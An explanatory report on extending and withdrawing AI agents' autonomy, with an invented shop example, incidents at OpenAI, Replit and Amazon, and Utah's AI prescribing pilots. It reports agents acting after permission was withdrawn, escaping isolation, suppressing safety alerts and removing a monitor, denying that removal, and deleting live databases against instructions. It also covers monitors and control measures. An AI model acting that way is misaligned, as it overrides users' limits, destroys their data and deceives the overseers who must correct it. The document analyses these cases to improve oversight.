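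Even a score based on finished tasks can miss unauthorised actions. Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before agents were due to change an order in τ-bench, the customer-service test. Four of the models made the change anyway in all 12 of their runs, and the test's official scorer gave every run full marks because it checked only the final state of the database.

### Earning trust on easy cases

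An agent can earn autonomy on easy cases and then use it on hard ones. Suppose the shop's agent handles 950 complaints with clear photos of broken items and 50 disputes about parcels that customers say never arrived. It gets all the photo cases right and ten of the disputes wrong, so it is 99% accurate overall but only 80% accurate on disputes. If the shop lets it decide both kinds of case alone, fraudsters will soon learn to claim that their parcels never arrived.

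The AWS design is the most exposed to this because it assigns one tier to the whole agent. At T1 an agent can only read and list, so it earns write access entirely through read-only work. Later, a run of 50 simple updates could help it gain full access, including to actions it has never performed. The Cloud Security Alliance also promotes the agent as a whole, but it limits the size and rate of transactions.

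Weber and Taneja reduce the problem by promoting each skill separately, and Khan and K S by promoting each class of task separately. How well either approach works depends largely on how broadly an organisation defines the skill or class. A single "refunds" category would hide the difference between photos and disputes. The shop should keep a separate record for each group of cases that differs in difficulty or possible loss, and extend autonomy only to groups with enough cases of their own. A fixed ceiling then limits the damage if the shop has grouped the cases badly.

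### Why withdrawal should be faster

Withdrawing autonomy by mistake usually costs much less than leaving it in place by mistake. Suppose the agent pays 30 small refunds a day and each review costs $2. A week of unnecessary reviews then costs $420. If the agent's serious error rate has jumped to 5%, it makes an average of 1.5 serious errors a day, which cost $750 at $500 each. Reviewers who catch 80% of them save $600 a day, so waiting one day for better evidence would cost more than a week of unnecessary reviews.

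For this reason, software should be able to lower an agent's level without asking anyone, whereas raising it should take a person's decision. The signals that justify lowering it include:

- a serious error, or more errors than the grant allows
- an attempt to do something outside the grant, even if the software blocked it
- signs that hidden instructions have influenced the agent
- a failed planted case, or a rise in the share of proposals that staff reject
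- cases unlike those in the agent's record
- a change to the agent, or monitoring that has stopped working

An agent's permissions may need to be reduced even if the agent hasn't changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent approved for certain levels of volatility and liquidity. If the market leaves that range, the evidence behind the approval no longer applies, and the agent might be limited to smaller trades, trades a human approves, or recommendations only. Shajari tested the software in scripted cases with a simulated broker. The tests show that the rules can run, but not that they prevent losses. The shop could apply the same idea before Christmas by requiring approval again if the share of disputed parcels doubles.

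Triggers that are too sensitive would make the agent useless. If the shop has accepted one serious error in 1,000 refunds, it should expect one about every 33 days from an agent that performs as agreed. It might pause the agent to investigate each error but withdraw its permission only after two in 300 refunds. An agent with the accepted error rate has about a 4% chance of making at least two serious errors in any given 300 refunds. An agent with a 5% error rate would trigger the withdrawal after 40 refunds on average, or less than a day and a half, if someone notices the errors at once.

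An agent that has lost a permission should have to qualify for it again. In Weber and Taneja's scheme, the agent must meet the full promotion rule and get a new authorisation. Restoring the permission automatically after a week without incidents would be worse, because there may have been no incidents only because people were approving the agent's actions.

### What to retest after an update

A model update is the clearest reason to lower an agent's level before anything has gone wrong, but other changes can also make a grant out of date. Zhang and Zhang describe six overlapping kinds, shown here with examples from the shop:

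| What changed | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions or memory | The supplier replaces the model | Measure the agent's performance again |
| Tools and access | The refund tool can now issue gift cards | Work out what the agent can now do and reset its limits |
| Delegation | A second agent starts checking photos | Give it only the authority that this subtask needs |
| Stage of the task | The agent goes from drafting refunds to paying them | Require separate permission for the new stage |
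| Trusted material | The agent saves customers' messages as lasting notes | Track where the notes came from and review them before serious actions |
| Safeguards | Someone changes the approval screen or the log | Stop the agent until a person confirms that the safeguards work |

Some approaches let a grant of permissions survive changes that the grant lists in advance. *Recursive Governance* (2026) is stricter about new model versions. Its procedure suspends the agent, discards the monitor's record of normal behaviour, retests the agent and reinstates it only if it passes. The monitor needs a new record because it would otherwise compare the new model with the old one, which could lead to false alarms or false reassurance.

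The stricter rule makes sense for payments because a new model can change every decision the agent makes. The shop can avoid most of the interruption by keeping the old version running while it tests the new one in shadow mode. It should replay past cases, repeat the attacks and planted cases, and check that the limits still hold. AWS's release process sets a good standard for the attacks, since a single unauthorised tool call blocks the new version. Once the new version passes, it can start with a lower daily limit while it builds a new record.

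Suppliers may also change a model without notice. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends fixing the model version where possible, logging it with every decision and replaying recorded faults after each update. The shop could also run the same 50 test cases every morning, which might reveal an unannounced change. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) treats permissions and approval policies as part of a software release, along with prompts and tools. A team that does this can restore an earlier version together with the limits that applied to it, as long as the supplier still offers the old model.

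### Why withdrawal fails in practice

Switching an agent off takes seconds, but someone then has to do its work. Suppose the shop has grown and its agent pays 400 refunds a day. Paying them by hand at six minutes each would take 40 hours a day, the work of five full-time employees. If the employees who used to do this work have left or are out of practice, managers will hesitate to withdraw the agent even when they have good reason to. The shop therefore needs to keep enough trained people for the most urgent cases and decide in advance which refunds can wait. It should also practise working without the agent. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions* recommends testing emergency stops and recovery plans every quarter. A useful test would have staff pay refunds by hand for a morning, because pressing the stop button doesn't show whether they can take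 over the agent's work.

Other systems may also depend on the agent. The warehouse might send a replacement only after the agent has labelled a complaint as genuine, so stopping the agent also stops the replacements. In the purchasing example from the Australian Signals Directorate, other agents gradually come to trust the purchasing agent's outputs, which lets one compromised agent do wider damage. The shop should list what uses the agent's outputs before it extends the agent's permissions. Often it can withdraw only the power to pay and let the agent keep sorting complaints, so the warehouse can still send replacements. If the agent may be compromised, the shop has to stop the agent's analysis too and end any authority the agent passed to other agents, which is much easier with a record of those transfers.

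The most serious delay usually comes before anyone decides to withdraw an agent's permissions. If a thief uses a customer's account, the customer may not complain for a month. An agent that pays 30 refunds a day with a serious error rate of 5% makes about 45 serious errors in 30 days, costing $22,500. Automatic demotion doesn't help if the first error isn't detected until day 30. The guidance warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that the logs may look legitimate when an attacker acts through a trusted agent.

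The shop can allow for this delay when it sets the daily limit:

daily limit ≤ loss the shop can afford ÷ days until it would notice

If the shop can afford to lose $6,000 in wrong payments and would notice a problem only after 30 days, the limit should be $200 a day, not $1,000. If daily checks of a random sample would reveal the problem within five days, the shop can raise the limit to $1,200.

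## How AI companies have given their agents more autonomy

The online shop is an invented example, but companies that build AI agents face the same decisions, and some have published what happened. Anthropic measured how much autonomy programmers give its coding agent. OpenAI widened, withdrew and restored its own agents' access several times in 2026. At Replit and Amazon, agents with access to live systems caused damage. In most of these cases, people extended autonomy to a whole session, model or system at once, and got the most useful evidence about the agent after something had gone wrong.

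### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on two sets of records. The first comes from Claude Code, where the company could follow each session from start to finish. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from other companies' agents that run on Claude. Anthropic could see each call in context but couldn't link the calls into sessions, so it doesn't know how those agents behave over a whole task. For privacy reasons, Claude classified the records, and the researchers checked its labels against internal data where they could.

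| Measure in Claude Code | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (users with under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with about 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% (users with about 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
| Length of the longest turns | Under 25 minutes (late September 2025) | Over 45 minutes (early January 2026) |
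| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. "Longest" means the 99.9th percentile, so only one turn in 1,000 lasts longer. Under full automatic approval, the agent acts without asking permission. Users had to switch this on, because the default at the time required them to approve each action.

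Anthropic interprets the first two rows as a change in how people supervise. New users approve every action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The figures fit that explanation, but interruptions are a weak sign of careful supervision. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). They also interrupt after the agent has started to act. Programmers can usually test and restore code, but a shop that interrupts a refund may already have lost the money.

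The rows also cover different people. The approval figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. They may also do harder work, which would lead to more interruptions no matter how closely they watch the agent.

Anthropic estimated that 80% of tool calls by other companies' agents came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person was involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

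Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates as upper bounds. Human involvement was also lower for complex tasks, at 67% of calls compared with 87% for the simplest. And 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 irreversible actions. The sample also includes calls that only read something, so the share of changes that were irreversible is higher. If about one call in five changes anything, as in the runs that Waghmare and Sufi replayed, that share is nearly 4%.

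Other gaps in the data could make the agents look more dangerous than they are. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests, and a customer may have staff who review an agent's work in ways that Anthropic can't see. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, so the averages are weak evidence about agents in medicine or finance.

### Could the agents handle more autonomy?

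Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It gives three reasons:

- The longest turns grew steadily between model releases. If better models had been the only cause, the length should have jumped with each release.
- Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, even though staff intervened less.
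- METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Even the longest turns in Claude Code were far shorter.

The first reason shows that new models weren't the only cause, but the other cause needn't have been unused ability. Anthropic itself mentions growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. By mid-February the number of users had doubled, and people had returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. If changes in the mix of users and tasks can shorten the longest turns, they could also have lengthened them earlier.

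The length of a turn is a poor measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work in shorter turns, with no loss of autonomy. An agent may also spend 45 minutes reading files without changing anything. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout, so the growth reflects a very small part of how people use the product.

Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem with the comparison to METR. METR's five hours is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate, while Claude Code's 45 minutes is the time the agent actually ran. METR also tested the model without human interaction or real consequences. More importantly, a 50% success rate would be far too low for an agent that pays refunds.

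The internal figures are the best evidence of the three because they come from real work. But Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's employees know the product unusually well. The figures therefore support a narrower claim, that many users could let Claude Code do more programming work between interruptions and still get useful results. They don't show that its actions would be safe without supervision, which depends on how often it makes serious mistakes and how much harm those mistakes do.

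On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This points to a way of giving an agent more freedom without leaving everything to the user. However, most of these stops concerned the work itself. Claude offered a choice between approaches in 35% of them and asked for approval before acting in only 11%. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

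Newer figures show heavier use but don't establish how much autonomy is safe. In a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. In August 2026, Anthropic made review by a second model the default, so the share of sessions without manual approval no longer depends only on how many users chose to change a setting.

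### OpenAI withdraws a model from staff and restores it

In 2026, OpenAI extended, withdrew and then restored autonomy. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that could work alone for very long periods. The company first let a limited group of employees use it under monitoring. Earlier models tended to stop when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for ways around it. Sometimes each step looked acceptable, but the full sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI's tests before this internal use had not revealed the behaviour.

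OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. After finding that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, it trained the model to remember them better. It built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. It also gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The company restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

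This is close to the cautious procedure the shop would follow, but the evidence for restoring access was weak. OpenAI developed the safeguards in response to the same failures it then replayed, so the replay was a poor test of whether they would catch new failures. A model may also behave differently in a replay by chance. The company published no count of actions caught and missed, and a few weeks without a serious problem can't rule out a rare one.

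### The pauses of August and September

In July, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during an internal cybersecurity test. They compromised part of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards for the test, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

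*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. The company then decided separately whether each type of work could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

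OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had focused on the training runs and staff use it considered riskiest and had not covered every run with tools. Under the new rules, automated systems examine a model's internal activity, its actions and any available reasoning. The systems are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't rule it out as a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

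Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning, because that reasoning can mislead these systems.

A second pause followed within weeks. The fullest account is 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safeguards. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access through a weakness in its isolation. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. If this was the most serious kind of alert, staff took far longer than the August rules allowed. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of protection.

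The company can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is in the system that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. But in September, most of the delay came before anyone gave the order. Software now addresses that delay by stopping the work automatically if the monitor finds that a model has reached the internet.

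### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing routine programming had weakened the monitoring of other AI work (Zorz, 2026, *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*). In one, a researcher told an agent not to post any messages during a task. The agent eventually applied this instruction to safety alerts too and suppressed them, so the monitor kept recording problems but no one was notified.

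In the second case, a user asked an agent to copy an existing set-up. The agent had an instruction never to disable the monitor, but it passed a looser version to a second agent, and they removed the monitor. When the user asked about this directly, the agent denied it.

Neither person had given permission to weaken the monitoring. The agents inferred permission from instructions about something else. In the second case, the safety requirement also became weaker as one agent passed it to another. OpenAI did not give either case its highest severity rating, and its systems did not stop either run. OpenAI had seen several other cases in which an agent started new work with monitoring turned off.

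OpenAI requires its staff to use an automated reviewer with its coding agent, and has updated the reviewer to look specifically for attempts to disable monitoring. The company also plans to require a safety case about monitoring for each category of work, and to end any work that lacks an adequate one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

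OpenAI has no satisfying explanation for the behaviour. The models may not have understood why monitoring matters, or they may have some tendency to evade it. To find out, OpenAI plans to compare the agents' behaviour in matched situations, rerun them from the same point and examine their internal activity. The answer would affect which training might help. Whichever explanation is right, the cases are a reason to keep monitors outside an agent's control in live work as well as in tests.

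People outside OpenAI sometimes learned late what its agents had done. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. An organisation that doesn't know about a breach can't fix the vulnerability or warn the people affected.

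On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on model behaviour from the previous six months. Under its disclosure policy, any employee can propose a case for publication, and an internal safety group settles any disagreements. The policy makes disclosure more likely, but OpenAI still controls what it publishes.

### Reviews between research, staff use and release

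OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's progress into research, staff use and release. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release. The table is based on the account in 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection | Evidence and checks |
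|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An environment cut off from the internet | Isolation and monitoring | Continual attempts by OpenAI's strongest models to break the isolation |
| Staff use | The internet, internal messages, source code and company systems | The model's own behaviour, automated filters and monitoring | Tests for known failures, replays of past coding work, and tests of how easily the model can be monitored |
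| Release | Customers' tasks and systems | The model's own behaviour, automated filters and later investigation | Wider safety tests, automated attacks, a review of alerts from staff use and, for the most capable models, outside testing |

These reviews control where a model may act and who may use it. Even in the research stage, the model takes huge numbers of actions inside its isolated environment, so the reviews don't limit it to analysis first. That makes sense for a company that builds general-purpose models, which has to see a model act before it can judge its behavior. The shop tests its agent in a simulation for the same reason.

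The step from research to staff use is still very large, and OpenAI describes it as a major change in risk. A company that sorted actions by kind could grant each type of access separately, for example by letting a model read the source code for a month before it can change anything. OpenAI says it monitors everything the model does at this stage, which makes the step safer but doesn't reduce how much access the model gains at once.

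The evidence also falls short of a full safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any such training run with their most advanced models. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

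OpenAI also judges its own evidence. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets its rules for dangerous capabilities, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Leaders who want to release a product therefore decide whether the evidence is good enough to release it.

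Outside assessors could reduce this conflict of interest. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' behaviour, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

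### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose product writes and runs software from plain-language requests. The agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's admission that it had violated explicit instructions.

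The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the database could not be restored. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while LatestLY reproduces a post in which Lemkin says the rollback worked. A user who believed the agent might have given up on data that still existed. People therefore need a way, independent of the agent, to check what they can undo.

Replit didn't dispute that its agent had deleted the data. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The cause is less clear. When Lemkin asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". A language model can produce such an explanation whether or not it is true, so this is poor evidence of the cause.

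Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a "planning-only" mode. Separating the databases is probably the most important change, because it can protect live data even when an agent ignores an instruction. Planning-only mode lets a user work out what to do with the agent without putting the live system at risk. This gives Replit the stage before action that an analysis-first approach requires, but the company was still developing it when customers could already let the agent act.

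### Amazon's coding agent

In mid-December 2025, a tool that Amazon Web Services customers use to track their costs was interrupted for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's summary, four people familiar with the matter described the event, and employees confirmed a second incident involving another Amazon coding tool.

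Amazon disputed the report. TechTarget describes a statement in which Amazon said there had been one outage, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions. Amazon told CRN that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). It also said that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

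The two explanations are compatible. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026) reports that the agent normally needed approval from two people before it could deploy changes. This time it inherited its operator's elevated permissions, and a configuration error gave it wider access than anyone intended. If this is right, a person made the permission error and the agent chose a destructive action within the access it had. Amazon can fairly say that another tool or an engineer could have caused the same outage with the same access. But someone who gives an agent broad access has to expect it to choose actions that an experienced engineer would reject.

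Amazon said it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. It later held an engineering meeting about outages linked to AI. Engineers blamed job cuts for a rise in urgent incidents, according to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Job cuts could also have contributed because an understaffed team has less time to review changes, whether people or agents propose them.

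### Who decided, and on what evidence

| Extension of autonomy | Evidence beforehand | Who decided | Order followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users switch on full automatic approval | Each user's own experience | The user | Approval came first by default, but the switch covers a whole session |
| OpenAI restores its long-running model to staff | Tests based on past failures, replays and new monitoring | OpenAI | Limited access came first, but the model could act from the start |
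| Replit's agent can change a live database | None made public | Replit, through the design of its product, and the customer | No |
| Amazon's agent changes a live system | None made public | Engineers, whose permissions the agent inherited | An approval stage existed, but the agent bypassed it |

OpenAI had the best evidence, but much of it came from failures when the company first extended autonomy. This is partly unavoidable, because some behaviour appears only in real use. Learning from failures is acceptable when the first step is small and easy to reverse, as with a model that a few monitored employees use. Replit and Amazon also learned from failures, but their agents could already delete something that customers depended on.

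Claude Code users could in principle collect good evidence about the agent's reliability, since they see hundreds of its actions before they turn on full automatic approval. But most of those actions are routine, and automatic approval also covers rare, dangerous ones such as deleting a database.

Amazon says nobody meant to give the agent the access it had. Masad's comment that the deletion should never have been possible suggests much the same about Replit. Better tests of either agent might not have helped, because nobody was considering evidence about whether to grant that access. A written list of what each agent could access, taken from its actual credentials, would have been more likely to expose the problem.

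## Staged automation in medicine, driving and government guidance

OpenAI, Replit and Amazon decided for themselves how much their agents could do. In medicine and driving, a company usually needs permission from a public authority, which can require stages and can revoke the permission. Utah has signed agreements under which AI systems prescribe medicines while doctors check less and less of the work. California issues a separate permit for each step towards a driverless car. Both states set out their stages in advance, but neither began with a system that only analyses. General government guidance on AI agents also recommends stages, but each organisation decides when to move between them.

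### How Utah's prescribing pilots work

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax state rules for one AI product for a limited time. The head of the agency that regulates the product's industry must also sign, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The first prescribing pilot, with the company Doctronic, went live in January 2026. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. A patient proves their identity and sends a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a prescription data service, and then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies,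 recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy; otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor.

The system can't start a new medicine, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see which renewals came from an AI and can send doubtful ones to a doctor.

A second pilot, with Legion Health, covers some psychiatric medicines. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that the AI must hand over any case with signs of self-harm, mania or severe side effects. Urgent cases are supposed to reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours. If a business day has eight hours, that could mean three business days, which is a long time for someone at risk of suicide.

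Nolla Health's pilot, which runs until 5 October 2027, goes further because its AI issues initial prescriptions. Adults in Utah can get acne creams and gels through an app that costs from $4.99 a month, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI chooses from treatments the company has already approved, using photos of the patient's face and structured medical information. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

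| Stage | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| The AI prescribes, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient, with daily reviews |
| The AI prescribes, and a doctor reviews a sample | 5–10% each month | A sample each week |

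(ASCO AI in Oncology describes Nolla's second stage as covering 500 patients, which would take it to the 600th.)

Both pilots therefore start at the human-approval stage. The companies supplied the evidence for skipping the earlier stages. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI and the clinicians chose the same main diagnosis in 81% of cases and compatible treatment plans in 99.2%. Doctronic's two founders were among the study's authors, and urgent care differs from renewing long-term medicines. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations in real cases. That figure is hard to use without the number of cases or a description of the disagreements.

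### What the first results show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the reviewer asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. Either the first or the second doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

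That second figure is biased in the AI's favor. Only cases with an objection went to a second doctor, who could therefore remove objections but not add any. A fair test would also have a second doctor review a random sample of the approved renewals.

The doctors also worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a fainting spell, the reviewer wouldn't know about it either, and the two would agree. Such agreement tests the AI's choice of action much better than it tests the AI's analysis, which an analysis-first approach would have tested first. It would be better to have a doctor interview some of the patients without seeing the AI's notes.

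In the other 28% of cases, the AI referred the renewal to a doctor instead of approving it. Reviewers thought 31% of these referrals were too cautious, and Doctronic said it could tune the system to approve more. Tuning would help patients who now wait for a doctor needlessly, but it would also change the system the state is studying. Cases from before the change would be weaker evidence about how often the tuned system wrongly approves renewals, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

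After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported that Doctronic's own analyses rated the cases where doctors and the AI disagreed as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

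Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The officials had also started an independent evaluation and removed one drug from the list. Removing a drug shows how autonomy can be withdrawn for one kind of action while the rest of the work continues.

### What 100 or 500 patients can reveal

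If doctors find no serious error in a stage, the clean-record bound from earlier gives the highest serious error rate that is still plausible. The table also shows the probability that an error of a given frequency occurs at least once. It assumes that each patient gets one prescription and that reviewers notice every error.

| Patients so far | Highest plausible rate after a clean record | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100 error | A 1-in-1,000 error | A 1-in-10,000 error |
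|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, end of first stage) | 3.0% | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 250 (Doctronic, end of first phase) | 1.2% | 92% | 22% | 2% |
| 500 (Nolla, end of second stage) | 0.6% | 99% | 39% | 5% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, end of second phase) | 0.2% | Over 99.9% | 71% | 12% |

Nolla's AI can therefore start prescribing alone even though its record doesn't rule out a rate of three serious errors per 100 patients. The first 100 patients would very probably reveal a mistake that affects one in 20, such as regularly choosing too strong a cream for sensitive skin, but probably not a dangerous allergic reaction that affects one in 1,000.

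The review would miss some harms no matter how many patients it included. A doctor who checks a prescription on the day it goes out won't learn about a rash that appears two weeks later unless someone follows up with the patient. If the AI mistakes a skin cancer for a blemish, the error might not be discovered for months, and a doctor who sees the same photo might make the same mistake. A patient may also fail to mention something important, such as a pregnancy.

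These limits matter less for acne creams than for most medicines. The AI has few treatments to choose from, a patient can stop using a cream, and daily review lets a doctor correct many mistakes early. Starting with a narrow, fairly reversible action is a sensible way to deal with a small sample.

Doctronic's thresholds are higher, but its task is far more varied. Its list has 191 medicines, so 250 patients is an average of between one and two per medicine. Even the full 1,250 would average only six or seven, and seven cases without an error are consistent with an error rate of 35%. Common medicines will have many more patients than average, and rare ones may have none. The list includes apixaban, a blood thinner, for which a wrong decision could contribute to a stroke or serious bleeding. The overall count could therefore look reassuring even if the state knew almost nothing about the drugs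 for which errors could do the most harm.

Reviewers are even less likely to find problems in the last phase. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and ten are seriously wrong. A 5% sample has a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has a 65% chance. A patient with a 30-day renewal may also have taken every pill before the monthly review.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. The state has said that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before it moves to the next phase, so officials have to decide what counts as consistent after they have seen the results. It is also unclear how many cases doctors will review in the second phase. Under the agreement they review every case, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10%.

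### The case for the pilots, and the doctors' objections

The main argument for the pilots is that many people struggle to see a doctor. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. The Utah Department of Commerce estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioural health care. Without an AI renewal, some patients would have a gap in treatment, which also carries risks.

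It is also fairer to compare the AI with doctors' ordinary practice than with perfection. Doctronic argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. When Utah considered whether the AI should need a patient's existing medical record, its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the benefits with the information doctors routinely have when they renew prescriptions. The state's later slides list improved requirements for access to records.

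The size of the benefit is uncertain. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that patients' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US and that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription. But his examples of friction include patients who can't afford the medicine, and faster renewals won't help them.

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. According to Fierce Healthcare, the board said it had learned of the pilot only after it went live. The state refused the next day. Officials argued in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal. That is a good reason to let the first phase continue,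 but it doesn't answer the objection to later phases, when the AI will act before a doctor reviews the renewal. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents doctors of internal medicine, made the fullest case against letting the AI renew prescriptions alone. It argued that a seemingly routine renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. The AI's agreement with doctors doesn't prove that it is safe across different patients and medicines, and reviewers may trust it too much. The college wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence about missed problems, medication errors and unequal effects on different groups before doctors reduce their review.

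The objection about agreement is the strongest, given how Doctronic collected its figures. The college's demand for independent evidence is also reasonable, but it doesn't set a threshold either, so it would be hard to tell when a company had met the demand. Some of the evidence the college wants, such as how patients fare after the AI acts alone, can come only from a trial that lets the AI act alone. A small trial with the safest medicines on the list could provide that evidence at less risk than moving all 191 to the next phase together.

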